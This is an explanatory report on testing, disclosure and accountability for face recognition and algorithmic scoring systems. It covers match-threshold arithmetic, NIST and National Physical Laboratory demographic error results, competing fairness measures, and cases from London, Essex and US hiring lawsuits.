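# Transparency, Accountability and Explainability Requirements for Biometric and Algorithmic Decision Systems

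## What are these systems, and what is demanded of them?

An automated decision system is software that uses data about a person to produce a score, match, ranking or recommendation, which somebody then uses to make a decision about them. Police forces, employers, banks, shops and welfare agencies all use such software, and most of it is one of two types. Biometric systems, such as the one that unlocks a phone when its owner looks at it, compare a face, fingerprint or voice with stored records to establish who someone is. Scoring systems use data about people to rank or classify them. For example, a bank's software may use a customer's financial history to estimate how likely they are to repay a loan.

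The developer of a system builds or supplies it (the European Union's AI Act calls this party the "provider"). The deployer is the police force, employer, bank or agency that uses it on people. Zuiderveen Borgesius (2018) observed in *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making*, a study for the Council of Europe, that other people have often made many of the important choices about a system before the deployer takes it over, and that the effects of those choices may appear only once the system is in use.

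This definition includes software that only advises. The British government, by contrast, says in its factsheet *Police use of facial recognition* (2025) that face recognition "is not automated decision making", because officers and trained operators always decide what to do with a suggested match. Zuiderveen Borgesius gives a reason for treating software that advises and software that decides together: people tend to follow a computer's advice, and an official without the time, context or skill to judge a case independently may rubber-stamp the result.

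Takeo Kanade built the first fully automatic face recognition system about fifty years ago for his doctorate. It compared the positions of landmarks such as the corners of the mouth. Programs trained on large numbers of photographs began to replace such methods in the late 1990s, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*, and large neural networks made face recognition substantially more accurate from the mid-2010s. Public concern grew over the same period, with the 2016 dispute over COMPAS, a program that scores American defendants on their risk of reoffending; Gender Shades, a 2018 study of software that guesses gender from faces; and the scandal in which Dutch authorities wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud.

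### Matching faces

Face recognition does two jobs. In one-to-one verification, the software compares two images to check whether they show the same person, as a border gate does with a traveller's face and passport photo. In one-to-many search, also called identification, it compares one image with a collection and returns a match, several candidates or nothing.

Police work relies on one-to-many search. In retrospective face recognition, an operator takes a still from CCTV, a phone or a doorbell camera after a crime and compares it with photographs of people the police have arrested. Forces run more than 25,000 such searches a month on Britain's Police National Database. In live face recognition, cameras on the street scan everyone who walks past, and software immediately compares each face with a watchlist of people the police or the courts want to find. Thirteen British forces had used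 live face recognition by November 2025, according to the *Police use of facial recognition* factsheet.

Both use the same calculation. A neural network, a program with a very large number of adjustable values called parameters, converts each face into a set of numbers. During training, the developer feeds it pairs of photographs and adjusts the parameters so that two pictures of the same person get a higher similarity score than pictures of two different people. The finished system can score faces that were not in the training set. Because similarity is a matter of degree, someone has to choose a match threshold, the score above which the system reports a possible match. London's Metropolitan Police used 0.6 from January 2020, moved to 0.62 for part of July 2024 and has used 0.64 since the end of that month, according to the High Court judgment in *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of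 Police for the Metropolis* (Holgate and Farbey, 2026).

Raising the threshold reduces false alerts but lets more wanted people pass unnoticed. The British government's guide for the public, also entitled *Police use of facial recognition* (2025), leaves the balance to the deployer, in this case the police. This arrangement can go wrong. When the American Civil Liberties Union ran photographs of members of Congress through Amazon's Rekognition software at the default threshold of 80%, the software falsely matched 28 of them to police mugshots. Amazon answered that its documentation recommended 99% for law enforcement. The ACLU replied that a product so inaccurate at its default setting, with so little guidance, was itself a danger.

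The accuracy of a face recognition algorithm cannot be stated as a single percentage, because changing the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases another. Patrick Grother, who has run the tests at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), made that point in Route Fifty's *How NIST helps facial recognition make better matches* (2018). One-to-many search needs two figures. The false positive identification rate is the share of searches for people who are not in the database that return a match above the threshold. The true positive identification rate is the share of searches for people who are in the database that return the right person. In 2023, the National Physical Laboratory, a British testing institute, examined the Metropolitan Police's software and found a true positive identification rate of 89% at the police's settings. The false positive identification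 rate was 1 in 6,000 with a watchlist of 10,000 images, and 1 in 60,000 with one of 1,000.

The length of the list makes that difference because every extra image is another chance of a mistake. NIST's *Relating 1:1 and 1:N False Positive Rates* sets out the arithmetic. Let FMR be the false match rate, the probability that a single comparison between two different people scores above the threshold, and let N be the number of images in the database. A search avoids a false positive only if all N comparisons stay below the threshold, so

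FPIR = 1 − (1 − FMR)^N

where FPIR is the false positive identification rate. When FMR is much smaller than 1/N, this comes to roughly N × FMR. The London figures fit: 1 in 6,000 with 10,000 images implies about one false match in 60 million single comparisons, and a list a tenth as long gives a tenth of the errors. A significant minority of algorithms search in another way, and some of them hold the rate steady however large the database grows. For the rest, an error rate means little without the length of the list. In 130 London deployments between September 2024 and May 2025 the average watchlist held 15,537 images.

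The false alert rate also depends on whether it is calculated per face scanned or per alert raised. From 1 January to 10 September 2024 the Metropolitan Police's cameras raised one false alert for every 33,435 faces, and 2.1% of all alerts were false. A passer-by will care about the first figure, while an officer who has just received an alert needs the second.

Retrospective searches may run with no effective threshold. In NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2021), a threshold of zero denotes investigative use. The system then returns the most similar faces, however weak the resemblance. A search for somebody who is not in the database therefore still yields a list of candidates, all of them wrong, and avoiding a misidentification depends on the people who check the list. A Tennessee woman spent nearly six months in jail over a bank fraud in North Dakota, a state that, according to the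 Federation of American Scientists, she had never visited. *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman who spent six months* (McConvey, 2026) reported her complaint that police there treated a face recognition result as probable cause without corroborating evidence.

A false alert from a live camera usually harms the person it identifies within minutes, in public. On 23 February 2024, Shaun Thompson, who volunteers with a group that works with young people affected by street violence, walked past police cameras near London Bridge station. The software found a close resemblance between his face and a watchlist photograph of his brother, for whom a court had issued an arrest warrant. *Britain's Facial Recognition Boom Runs on Police Policy, Not Statute* (Ball, 2026) reports that police told Thompson he was a "wanted man". Although the officers doubted that he was the man on the list,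 they questioned him and threatened him with arrest when he declined to give fingerprints. He proved his identity with a copy of his passport photograph on his phone.

### Scoring people

Most modern scoring systems learn from past cases. The developer chooses an outcome to predict, collects records in which that outcome is known, and uses software to find which characteristics correlate with it. For a spam filter, people label old messages as spam or not spam, and the program finds the phrases and sender addresses that distinguish them. These correlations make up the model, which the deployer applies to new cases.

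People roughly agree on what spam is but much less on what makes a good employee, and Zuiderveen Borgesius uses hiring to show how the chosen definition can put some groups at a disadvantage. An employer might define a good employee by sales or by punctuality. If poorer staff live further out and depend on unreliable buses, a model trained to predict punctuality will rate them lower even where they do the job better, and it will put immigrants at a disadvantage if they are on average poorer. The past decisions used to train a model may also be biased. In the 1980s a British medical school developed a program to sort applications based on its files from earlier years, and the program discriminated against women and people with an immigrant background because the earlier selectors had done so.

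This could happen without anyone at the school writing a rule against women, which is one reason such systems are hard to check by reading them. A points table that a clerk could add up by hand is easy to inspect, but a large neural network is not. The publicly available networks for face recognition have tens of millions of parameters, and no single parameter stands for anything a person would recognise as a reason. Companies that sell the leading face recognition systems also reveal little about how those systems work or what data went into them. A court can order a company to hand over its model, but that would not make the parameters understandable.

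In January 2026, job seekers Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik sued Eightfold AI, which sells hiring software to companies including Microsoft and PayPal. They allege that the company secretly compiled dossiers on applicants and gave each a "likelihood of success" score from 0 to 5, according to the National Law Review. The software also allegedly labelled applicants with terms such as "team player" or "introvert" before any human had read their applications (Akin Gump, *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use*, 2026). "I think I deserve to know what's being collected about me," Kistler said (Legal Reader, *Job-Seekers Sue Eightfold AI for “Gatekeeping” Resumes*, 2026). Eightfold disputes the claims (Kulp, *Job seekers are suing an AI hiring tool used by Microsoft*, 2026).

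### Testing, disclosure and reasons

Critics and legislators have asked for three things in response to such cases: independent testing, disclosure and explanation. They serve different readers.

An independent test measures a system's performance and is designed and run by a body other than the system's developer or deployer. The results are most immediately useful to the deployer, who can use them to decide whether to buy a system and where to set the threshold. A regulator can use them to see whether errors affect one group more than others. The National Physical Laboratory found that the search algorithm on the Police National Database was, in a limited set of circumstances, more likely to wrongly include people from some demographic groups in its results. The Home Office has since procured another algorithm, and the Home Secretary asked the police inspectorate to examine how forces use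 such searches. Independent tests also give the public a check on the seller's claims. Scoring systems seldom have a right answer as clear as a person's identity, so the usual way to assess them is an audit, which examines a system's outcomes, data or workings against a stated standard. Neither a test nor an audit can establish whether the system was wrong about a particular person.

Disclosure can be general or individual. General disclosure tells the public that a system exists, where it operates and under what rules, so that voters, journalists and campaigners can debate it and regulators know where to look. The Metropolitan Police, for example, publishes its policy, normally announces deployments in advance and puts up signs. Individual disclosure tells a particular person that a system played a part in a decision about them. Without it, someone in Kistler's position can't contest a report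 because they don't know it exists. *Kistler v. Eightfold AI*, by the plaintiffs' lawyers at Outten & Golden, compares the company's evaluations to employment background checks and says that applicants get no notice that a report exists, no access to it and no chance to dispute errors.

An explanation gives the reasons for one result. The affected person can use it to correct a false record, argue that a reason was irrelevant or unlawful, or do better next time. An official who reviews the case also needs it, because otherwise there is only a number to agree or disagree with. Even a wrong reason is useful if it is specific, because the person can check it against their own record. Jill Hughes, a plaintiff in a separate lawsuit against the software company Workday, says she was told in some rejections that she lacked a job's minimum requirements when she met them. ITPro's *‘The claims in the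 suit are false’* reported that Workday rejects the suit's claims.

Kistler and Thompson, who were wrongly or allegedly wrongly judged, would need different information. Kistler would need to know that a score existed, what data went into it and from where, what raised or lowered it, and whether the employer relied on it. If the suspicion were discrimination, Kistler would also need figures for many applicants, because one applicant's file cannot show how the system treats other groups. Thompson had less need for an explanation of how the software made the match, because comparing the two photographs would have shown him most of what had happened. He needed to know that a camera alert had led to the stop, whose picture he had matched, and what officers may do in response to an alert. Under current policy, an alert alone is not sufficient grounds for arrest, search or detention. The threshold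 and the false alert rate would matter later, if he wanted to argue that the system was unfit for use and that he had not just been unlucky.

### Accountability

Accountability is a duty to answer for a decision to someone who can impose consequences, such as reversing it, ordering compensation, issuing a fine or banning the system. Information helps that person judge the answer, but it does not create the duty to answer or the power to impose consequences.

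New York's police department has clear, detailed written rules under which a face recognition result is only an investigative lead and does not establish probable cause. Its officers nevertheless arrested Trevis Williams after a false match. The victim had picked him out of a photo lineup, although he was eight inches taller and 70 pounds heavier than the man she first described. The Federation of American Scientists suggests attaching legal consequences to breaches of the rules, such as excluding the resulting evidence. In Britain, a data protection regulator, an equality commission, an inspectorate, a complaints investigator, a biometrics commissioner and the courts all have some power over police face recognition. The government itself calls this arrangement "fragmented".

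Thompson sued, and the Metropolitan Police paid him a settlement and replaced its policy. A statement from the claimants' side, in Local Government Lawyer's *High Court upholds Metropolitan Police live facial recognition policy*, credits the case with both results, though Holgate and Farbey note that the police had decided on 14 March 2024, ten weeks before the claim, to review the policy. Thompson and Silkie Carlo, the director of the campaign group Big Brother Watch, then challenged the new policy and lost in April 2026. Nobody disputed that the new policy was public and comprehensible. The High Court of Justice's *Press Summary* (2026) explains that the court considered whether the policy left officers so much discretion that their decisions could be arbitrary, and held that it did not. Judging the merits of scanning crowds was outside the court's role. Thompson has said he will appeal.

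The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection regulator, barred the American pharmacy chain Rite Aid from using face recognition in its stores for five years after staff followed, confronted and searched customers because of false matches. The commission also faulted the company for having no procedure for tracking false alerts, which left it without the records it would have needed to defend itself.

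## How do independent laboratories test face recognition?

Much of the present demand for testing by demographic group goes back to *Gender Shades*, a 2018 audit by the computer scientists Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru. They took 1,270 photographs of members of parliament from three African and three European countries, labelled each by sex and skin tone, and sent them to online services from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that guess whether a face is a man's or a woman's. The services were roughly 88% to 94% accurate overall, which hid large differences between groups. All three did worst on darker-skinned women, with error rates between 20.8% and 34.7%, while none misclassified more than 0.8% of lighter-skinned men.

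Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the audit in *Actionable Auditing* (2019). Error rates on darker-skinned women had fallen to 1.5% for Microsoft, 4.1% for Face++ and 17% for IBM. Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered, had error rates of 31.4% and 22.5%. Being named in public seems to have pushed the first three companies to improve. But the second audit used the same photographs as the first, so a company could have tuned its software to them.

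Both audits tested how well systems guess a person's sex, which is a different task from recognising who the person is. NIST tested face recognition in a study published in December 2019, which covered 189 algorithms from 99 developers and about 18 million photographs. It counted missed matches (false negatives) and false matches (false positives) separately for each demographic group. Summarising the findings in a June 2026 talk, *Face Recognition*, NIST's Patrick Grother said that false positives were more common among women, East Asian and African people, the old and the very young (Grother, 2026). NIST advised buyers to "know your algorithm" because the size of these differences varied so much between algorithms.

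### The steps of a test

A laboratory needs photographs that the developer has never seen, because a developer who has them can train its software on them. NIST keeps its photo collections private and runs the software on its own computers. Developers send NIST compiled programs, which it can run but not read, so the results show how well an algorithm performs but not how it works.

The laboratory loads some of the photographs into a reference database, or gallery. It then searches for people who are in the gallery ("mated" searches) to measure the true positive identification rate, and for people who are not ("non-mated" searches) to measure the false positive identification rate.

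Both error rates depend on the threshold, and each developer scores resemblance on its own scale. One algorithm's scores may run from 0 to 1 and another's from 300 to 10,000, and NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) warns that none of these scores can be read as the probability of a match. To compare algorithms fairly, a tester therefore sets each one's threshold so that they all make one error equally often, then compares how often they make the other.

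Finally, the laboratory calculates the rates for each group and tests whether chance could explain the differences. This significance test produces a p-value, which is the probability of a gap at least as large as the one observed if the groups did not really differ. By convention, a difference with a p-value below 0.05 is considered statistically significant.

ISO/IEC 19795 is the international standard for measuring and reporting biometric performance. Part 1 defines the error rates and sets out how to plan and report a test. Part 2 covers technology evaluations, which run stored images through an algorithm, and scenario evaluations, in which people use a complete system in a simulated setting. Part 10, published in 2024, covers differences in performance between demographic groups. The series leaves the pass mark to whoever buys, certifies or regulates the system.

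### NIST's results in 2026

More than 350 algorithms have entered the one-to-one test in NIST's programme, now called the Face Recognition Technology Evaluation. Even mid-ranked algorithms are accurate. One that came 112th in one category wrongly rejected 1.08% of genuine pairs at a threshold that accepts only one false pair in a million (Biometric Update, *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm*). The leading algorithms now score so similarly on the established benchmarks that competition is moving to difficult photographs and differences between groups (Singal, 2026, *NIST 1:1 results show facial verification accuracy race is tightening*). Since October, newcomers to the one-to-many test have first had to meet a minimum one-to-one accuracy (Singal, 2026, *NIST sets new accuracy threshold for entry into 1:N face recognition evaluation*).

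In the largest one-to-many test, algorithms search mugshots of 12 million people. IDEMIA Public Security (2026), part of a French biometrics company, says its algorithm came first in that test and in most others. Grother demonstrated a search for a 2004 portrait of himself among photographs of 12 million other people. Recent algorithms ranked the 2004 portrait first, with a high score, even when the search photograph was a full profile taken ten years later.

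According to Grother, a search will succeed every time if the algorithm is a recent leading one, the person is in the database, the stored photograph is not too old, nobody has manipulated the image and its quality is reasonable. Searches fail when one of these conditions does not hold. For example, an algorithm from the American company Clearview AI missed 15.5% of women and 22.3% of men whose stored photograph dated from their early teens, ten years before the search. The software still cannot tell identical twins apart. Very small images can also produce high similarity scores between strangers, a particular risk with distant cameras.

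Differences between groups remain large for many algorithms. NIST measures them by searching a gallery of about 350,000 people with photographs of about 650,000 people. It has no record of ethnicity, so it uses country of birth, and sorts people into eight groups by sex and region (Eastern Europe, West Africa, East Asia and South Asia). It sets each algorithm's threshold so that 0.2% of searches for Eastern European women who are not in the gallery return a false match. With one algorithm, the rate for East Asian women at the same threshold was about 40%, or 200 times higher. With another, no group's rate was more than three times that of Eastern European women.

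Part of the 200-fold gap comes from the gallery, which holds 94,115 East Asian women but only 27,994 Eastern European women. False matches mostly occur within a group, so an East Asian woman has over three times as many people she could be mistaken for. Adjusting for this difference leaves a gap of roughly 60 times, which is due to the algorithm.

An imbalance in the gallery can also work the other way. NIST gives the example of a gallery of 20,000 women and 80,000 men. Suppose that the software confuses two women once in 100,000 comparisons and two men once in 10 million, and never confuses a woman with a man. The approximate false positive rates are

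women: 20,000 × 1/100,000 = 0.2

men: 80,000 × 1/10,000,000 = 0.008

A thousand searches for women who are not in the gallery would produce 200 false matches, compared with 8 for the same number of searches for men who are not in it, even though women make up only a fifth of the gallery.

Critics have objected that NIST's photographs are too good to represent real use. NIST accepts that it does not have every kind of bad image, but says the gaps in false positives appear even with excellent portraits. It attributes these gaps to developers who did not train their algorithms on diverse faces or to equalise the rates. Grother notes that some Chinese algorithms have low false match rates on Chinese faces, which fits that explanation. False negatives, by contrast, often come from the photography, such as poor exposure of dark skin or a camera at the wrong height for a tall person.

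### The algorithm behind the Police National Database

NIST ranks algorithms by testing them on American government photographs. A police force also needs to know how its own software performs on the people it is likely to search for. The British government commissioned the National Physical Laboratory to measure this for the Cognitec algorithm, which searches the custody photographs on the Police National Database.

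The test used a collection of photographs assembled for the Metropolitan Police in 2022. It covered 401 volunteers aged 12 to 76, recruited from agencies for actors and extras and from the police cadets. Of these, 98 described themselves as Asian, 111 as Black, 168 as White and 24 as mixed or other. Each sat for custody-style portraits, and nearly all also took a selfie and had pictures taken with a police-style phone and an ordinary camera. The reference database held about 180,000 real custody images, with roughly 30,000 from each combination of sex and the three main ethnic groups.

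The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) describes using the same volunteers to test searches with and without a true match in the database. The laboratory put one portrait of each volunteer in the database and used their other photographs to run 3,513 searches with a true match. It then ran 3,914 searches without one by leaving out the portrait of the volunteer being searched for.

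With no threshold, the algorithm ranked the right person first in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches. It ranked the right person second in two others and could not process the remaining photograph. Since a search without a threshold always returns somebody, the laboratory repeated the analysis at several threshold settings.

| Threshold | True positive rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% |
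| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% |
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% |

The laboratory compared true positive rates between groups at a threshold of 0.9, where there were no false positives, and false positive rates at a threshold of 0.8. The last column below uses the false positive rate to show how many of 10,000 searches for people not in the database would return at least one wrong person.

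| Group | True positive rate at 0.9 | False positive rate at 0.8 | False matches per 10,000 searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 91.3% | 0.04% | 4 |
| Asian | 97.9% | 4.0% | 400 |
| Black | 86.9% | 5.5% | 550 |
| Black men | 83.0% | 0.4% | 40 |
| Black women | 90.1% | 9.9% | 990 |

At a threshold of 0.8, the false match rate was low for Black men but 25 times as high for Black women, a difference hidden by the average for Black people. At 0.9, the algorithm missed 17% of the Black men who were in the database, the highest rate for any group. Raising the threshold therefore removed the gap in false matches but created one in missed matches.

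Some of these estimates are more certain than others. Each volunteer supplied about ten photographs, and a woman who resembles somebody in the database may produce several false matches, so the number of people affects the precision of the estimates more than the number of searches does. The standard error for Black women was 2.6 percentage points, which puts the true rate between about 5% and 15%. The White rate is less certain relative to its size. White volunteers account for around 1,600 of the 3,914 searches, so 0.04% corresponds to about one false match. The ratio between the Black and White rates, about 140 to 1, is only a rough estimate, because one more false match among White volunteers would have roughly halved it.

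It is much more certain that the gap exists. The p-values were below 0.001 both for White people against Asian and Black people together and for Black women against Black men. The difference between Asian and Black people was not significant. The laboratory ran several such tests without adjusting for their number, although each extra test adds another chance of finding a difference that isn't real. A strict adjustment for the six comparisons of false positive rates would lower the significance threshold from 0.05 to about 0.008. The gap between White people and the other two groups would easily remain significant, but the gap between women (3.8%) and men (1.5%), with a p-value of 0.025, would not.

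The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) says that at the setting police use, the algorithm finds the true match in over 99% of searches, and that it is more likely to wrongly include people from some groups in its results "in a limited set of circumstances". In the laboratory's results, the algorithm finds that many true matches only at a threshold of about 0.8 or lower. At those thresholds, at least one in ten searches for a Black woman who was not in the database returned someone else, so the circumstances do not seem very limited. The police once raised the threshold but then reversed the change.

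### Who a false match harms

In a retrospective search, the person in the search photograph is unknown and usually not present. If the software returns the wrong name, that person is unharmed and may even benefit, but the person whose custody photograph came back may become a suspect in a crime they had nothing to do with. With a live camera, a wrong match harms the passer-by, who may be stopped, as Shaun Thompson was.

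The rates above describe the people in the search photographs, so the National Physical Laboratory also counted the demographic groups of the people the system wrongly returned as candidates. Most belonged to the same group as the person searched for. At a threshold of 0.7, with equal numbers of searches for each group, Black women made up 37% of the top wrong candidates and White men 4%, although the database held equal numbers of images of both groups.

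Because the police search for some groups more often than others, the laboratory reweighted the searches to match arrests in England and Wales. Black women's share of the wrong candidates then fell to 9%, and White men's rose to 29%. The laboratory concluded that the choice of whom to search for can affect the outcome more than the algorithm's bias does. Comparing these shares with the arrest figures still shows the algorithm's effect. Black women were about 1% of arrests but 9% of the wrong candidates, Asian men were 7% of arrests but 27% of the wrong candidates, and White men were 69% of arrests but 29% of the wrong candidates.

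The rates in the table cannot be applied directly to police searches. They come from an artificially balanced database of 180,000 images, while the real one has about 19 million searchable images, according to the Home Office, or over a hundred times as many. If the algorithm followed the usual formula for database size and the two collections had a similar make-up, a false positive rate of 2.7% in the test would rise to about 94% with the real database. The laboratory did not test whether Cognitec's algorithm follows this formula, and some algorithms do not.

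A trained operator and an investigating officer must both check any candidate, and the laboratory did not examine how many wrong candidates they catch.

### The replacement

The laboratory used the same photographs to test the Idemia algorithm, the Home Office's replacement for Cognitec's. All 3,513 searches with a true match ranked the right person first. The lowest score for a true match was 3,981 and the highest for a wrong person was 3,051, so any threshold between the two gave no errors for any group (National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025)).

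Differences reappeared outside that range. At a threshold of 2,010, 5% of searches for absent people returned a false match overall, but the rate was 9.1% for Black women and 3.2% for White women. Only the differences by age were statistically significant at this threshold. At 7,727, the algorithm found 95% of true matches overall, with rates of 97.4% for Asian people, 95.2% for White people and 92.5% for Black people. Those differences were statistically significant.

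The new algorithm is clearly better than the old one, but it may still make errors. Finding none in 3,914 searches is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 8 in 10,000. For Black women, who account for fewer than 600 of the searches, the limit is about 50 in 10,000. The real limits are higher, because both figures assume that the searches are independent and they are not.

The photographs were also easier to match than much of what the police collect. Faces were in focus and fully in frame, with about 200 pixels between the eyes. The National Physical Laboratory notes that poorer images shift the scores and may require a different threshold. The volunteers included one pair of identical twins, whose pictures scored as high against each other as two pictures of one person usually do, and the laboratory excluded those comparisons. A test on unrelated volunteers will include few close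 relatives, but the false alert that led to Thompson's stop came from his resemblance to his brother. Testing a live system on the street, as researchers did in Essex, requires a different design.

### When fairness measures disagree

A single measure of fairness helps a buyer compare dozens of algorithms, each with error rates for eight or more groups. According to NIST, ISO/IEC 19795-10 requires two such measures. The first is the highest group's error rate divided by the geometric mean of all the groups' rates (for n groups, the nth root of the rates multiplied together). The second is the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality. It can be calculated as the average difference in error rate between every pair of groups, divided by twice the average rate. For both measures, a lower figure means more equal treatment.

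They can disagree. Take two invented systems, with false matches per 10,000 searches for four groups:

| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Group 4 | Highest ÷ geometric mean | Gini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 1 | 400 | 400 | 400 | 4.47 | 0.33 |
| System B | 100 | 100 | 100 | 400 | 2.83 | 0.43 |

System B is fairer by the first measure and System A by the second. The very low rate for Group 1 lowers A's geometric mean, while A does better on the Gini coefficient because it treats three of the four groups alike. Both results are correct, because the measures are based on different ideas of what is unfair. Choosing which measure should count is not a question mathematics can settle.

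The same thing happens with real results and simpler measures. At a threshold of 0.75, Cognitec's algorithm had a false positive rate of 38.5% for Black women and 1.6% for White men. At 0.7, the rates were 71.6% and 8.4%. The lower threshold looks fairer if the gap is measured as a ratio, which falls from 24 to 8.5, but much worse if it is measured as a difference, which grows from 36.9 to 63.2 percentage points. The lower threshold also raises the false positive rate for everyone, which the ratio doesn't show. At 0.8, White men had no false matches, so the ratio of any other group's rate to theirs is undefined, as is the measure that uses the geometric mean.

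*Certifying fairness in face recognition* (Sanon, 2026) reports that research by Fime, a testing company, and academic partners found no single measure that can reliably assess demographic bias in face recognition. A certifier that chooses the measure after seeing the results can therefore, in effect, decide which product does best. A certificate is more informative if the certifier fixes the measure, threshold, database size and groups in advance and publishes every group's error rates with their margins of error. The certifier could also cap the error rate for the worst-affected group, because a ratio between groups can improve while that group's rate stays high. NIST similarly advises those who run the systems to set the threshold by whichever group has the most false positives. NIST publishes measurements and does not certify products, although some laws refer to its results.

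The National Physical Laboratory used a different criterion, counting a system as equitable if the groups do not differ, if the differences are not statistically significant, or if they are of no consequence to the people affected. The second condition is weak because a smaller test is less likely to find a significant difference, which makes the system more likely to pass. At a threshold of 0.85, the Cognitec algorithm produced false matches in 1.2% of searches for Black women and in none for White people. The laboratory judged the variation at that setting too small to be statistically significant, but the same gap might well have been significant in a test with more volunteers.

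## Do laboratory results hold when police and shops use the system?

Laboratory testers choose the photographs, database and threshold for a test. When police or shops use the system, they choose the database and threshold, but the quality of the photographs depends on the camera, the light and whether people look up.

### What changes outside the laboratory

The live face recognition procedure that Essex Police (2026) adopted in April describes the conditions the cameras need. They should capture faces almost head-on, as in a passport photo, so they usually have to be much lower than ordinary CCTV. Current systems typically need at least 100 pixels between the eyes. Light should fall evenly on every face, so strong sun is a problem. A typical two-megapixel camera can cover three or four people side by side, and in a dense crowd people hide the faces of those behind them.

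The conditions in which a system is used can affect its accuracy as much as who is being scanned. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) describes a test of the software that Essex Police uses, on video from five police deployments in London and Cardiff in 2022. The software recognised 84% of the volunteers on one day in Oxford Street and 93% on another at Piccadilly Circus, although all five days were bright and sunny. That difference was statistically significant and slightly larger than the differences between demographic groups.

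The watchlist also differs from the one used in the laboratory. Its photographs may be several years old or come from the families of missing people. Because false matches mostly occur within a demographic group, a list with many young Black men makes a false alert more likely for other young Black men. The laboratory used a list of 180,000 images, while Essex's lists average about 2,000, so the raw laboratory result overstates how many false alerts to expect in Essex.

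Deployers can also choose a threshold that nobody has tested on their software. Essex Police once said it would use "0.6 or above" to treat groups equally, according to Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause*. That figure came from a test of the NEC algorithm used in London, and its scores are not comparable with those of Essex's software. Shops may also use poor watchlist photographs, as Rite Aid did, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

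### Blurred and badly lit photographs

In *Accuracy and Fairness of Facial Recognition Technology in Low-Quality Police Images*, Cuellar, To and Mehrotra (2025) measured how poor photographs affect a search. They generated 50,000 faces by computer, because software can blur or turn such faces by an exact amount. They used another program to label each face by sex and race, and discarded children's faces and any that could not be edited properly.

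In each run, the researchers put 167 faces in a database and searched it with 167 photographs, 83 of people in the database and 84 of people who were not. They degraded the search photographs by altering contrast, brightness, motion blur, head angle or resolution, one at a time. They cut resolution to as little as 1% of the original. They repeated the experiment 256 times with ArcFace, an open-source algorithm, at its developers' recommended threshold.

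Blur and low resolution caused the largest rise in missed matches. False matches were most common when the photographs were close to their original quality, probably because a badly blurred face does not resemble anyone closely enough to pass the threshold. The highest rate of false matches was about a twentieth of the highest rate of missed matches. Both kinds of error were generally more common for women and Black people. As image quality fell, the gap between groups narrowed for false matches but widened for missed matches.

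A search with a fixed threshold will usually return no candidates for a bad photograph. If the search has no threshold, blur makes the right person less likely to appear near the top of the list.

The experiment is only a rough guide to police work. Its database was tiny and its faces were artificial. A real CCTV still may be dark, blurred and taken from above at the same time. Cuellar and colleagues also kept the database photographs sharp, but poor watchlist photographs contributed to the problems in Essex.

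### How police raised a threshold and lowered it again

In September 2024, police chiefs learned from a National Physical Laboratory review for the Home Office that the facial recognition algorithm on the Police National Database was more likely to suggest the wrong people when the search photograph showed a woman, a Black person or someone aged 40 or under. The National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates the forces, ordered a higher threshold. According to council documents quoted by Wilding and Boffey in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, the change "significantly reduces the impact of bias".

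The council reversed the order a month later. The share of searches that returned a possible match had fallen from 56% to 14%, and forces complained that "a once effective tactic, returned results of limited benefit". The Home Office published the laboratory's findings in December 2025, about 15 months after police chiefs learned of the bias. Wilding and Boffey revealed the reversal the following week, but the Home Office and the council refused to tell them which threshold the police were using.

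The fall to 14% meant that, in every 100 searches, 42 that would have returned at least one candidate now returned none. Some of those candidates were wrong, so the fall does not measure how many useful leads the police lost. In the laboratory, raising the threshold from 0.8 to 0.9 removed every false match and about 7% of the true ones. In a database a hundred times larger, more of the lost candidates would be wrong, while poorer photographs would push more true matches below the threshold. The council did not know how many candidates investigators had confirmed, so it could not tell useful leads from false ones. Pete Fussey, who once reviewed the Metropolitan Police's use of the technology, asked whether face recognition "only becomes useful if users accept racial and gender biases".

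The test found the fault in time for the police to reduce it. But the organisations that decided whether to keep the safer setting wanted more leads, and no rule required them to follow the result or defend their choice to an outsider. William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, responded that oversight requires "timely publication of relevant research", and asked the Home Office to consider how to keep regulators informed. A regulator who knew of the result in September 2024 could have challenged the reversal in October.

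The policing minister told Parliament that police could use the replacement algorithm at settings with no statistically significant bias. In *Facial Recognition Technology* (2026), a letter to the Home Secretary, the Joint Committee on Human Rights asked whether police had to use those settings, whether forces outside the pilot were still using the old algorithm, and how the Home Office counted arrests that followed a wrong identification.

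### The Cambridge trial in Essex

Essex Police began using live face recognition in August 2024, with an algorithm from the Israeli company Corsight. When it chose the software, the force relied on Corsight's account of American tests. NIST held no information to support the accuracy figures Corsight cited, according to Computer Weekly's *Essex Police halts live facial recognition over bias and accuracy risks*. The force later commissioned the University of Cambridge to run a trial.

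In February 2025, 188 paid actors walked past police cameras operated from marked vans in Chelmsford. At the force's threshold of 55 on a scale of 1 to 100, the cameras recognised 50.7% of the people on the watchlist, Biometric Update reports. They recognised men more often than women, and Black participants more often than others. The gap between Black and White participants was about ten percentage points, according to *Equality impact assessment* (Jennings, 2026), the force's own review of how the system affects different groups.

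This gap is in correct matches, so it affects people the police are looking for. The cameras are more likely to overlook a White person who is missing or wanted for robbery than a Black person in the same position. The gap does not make passers-by who are not on the list more likely to be stopped, whereas a higher false match rate would.

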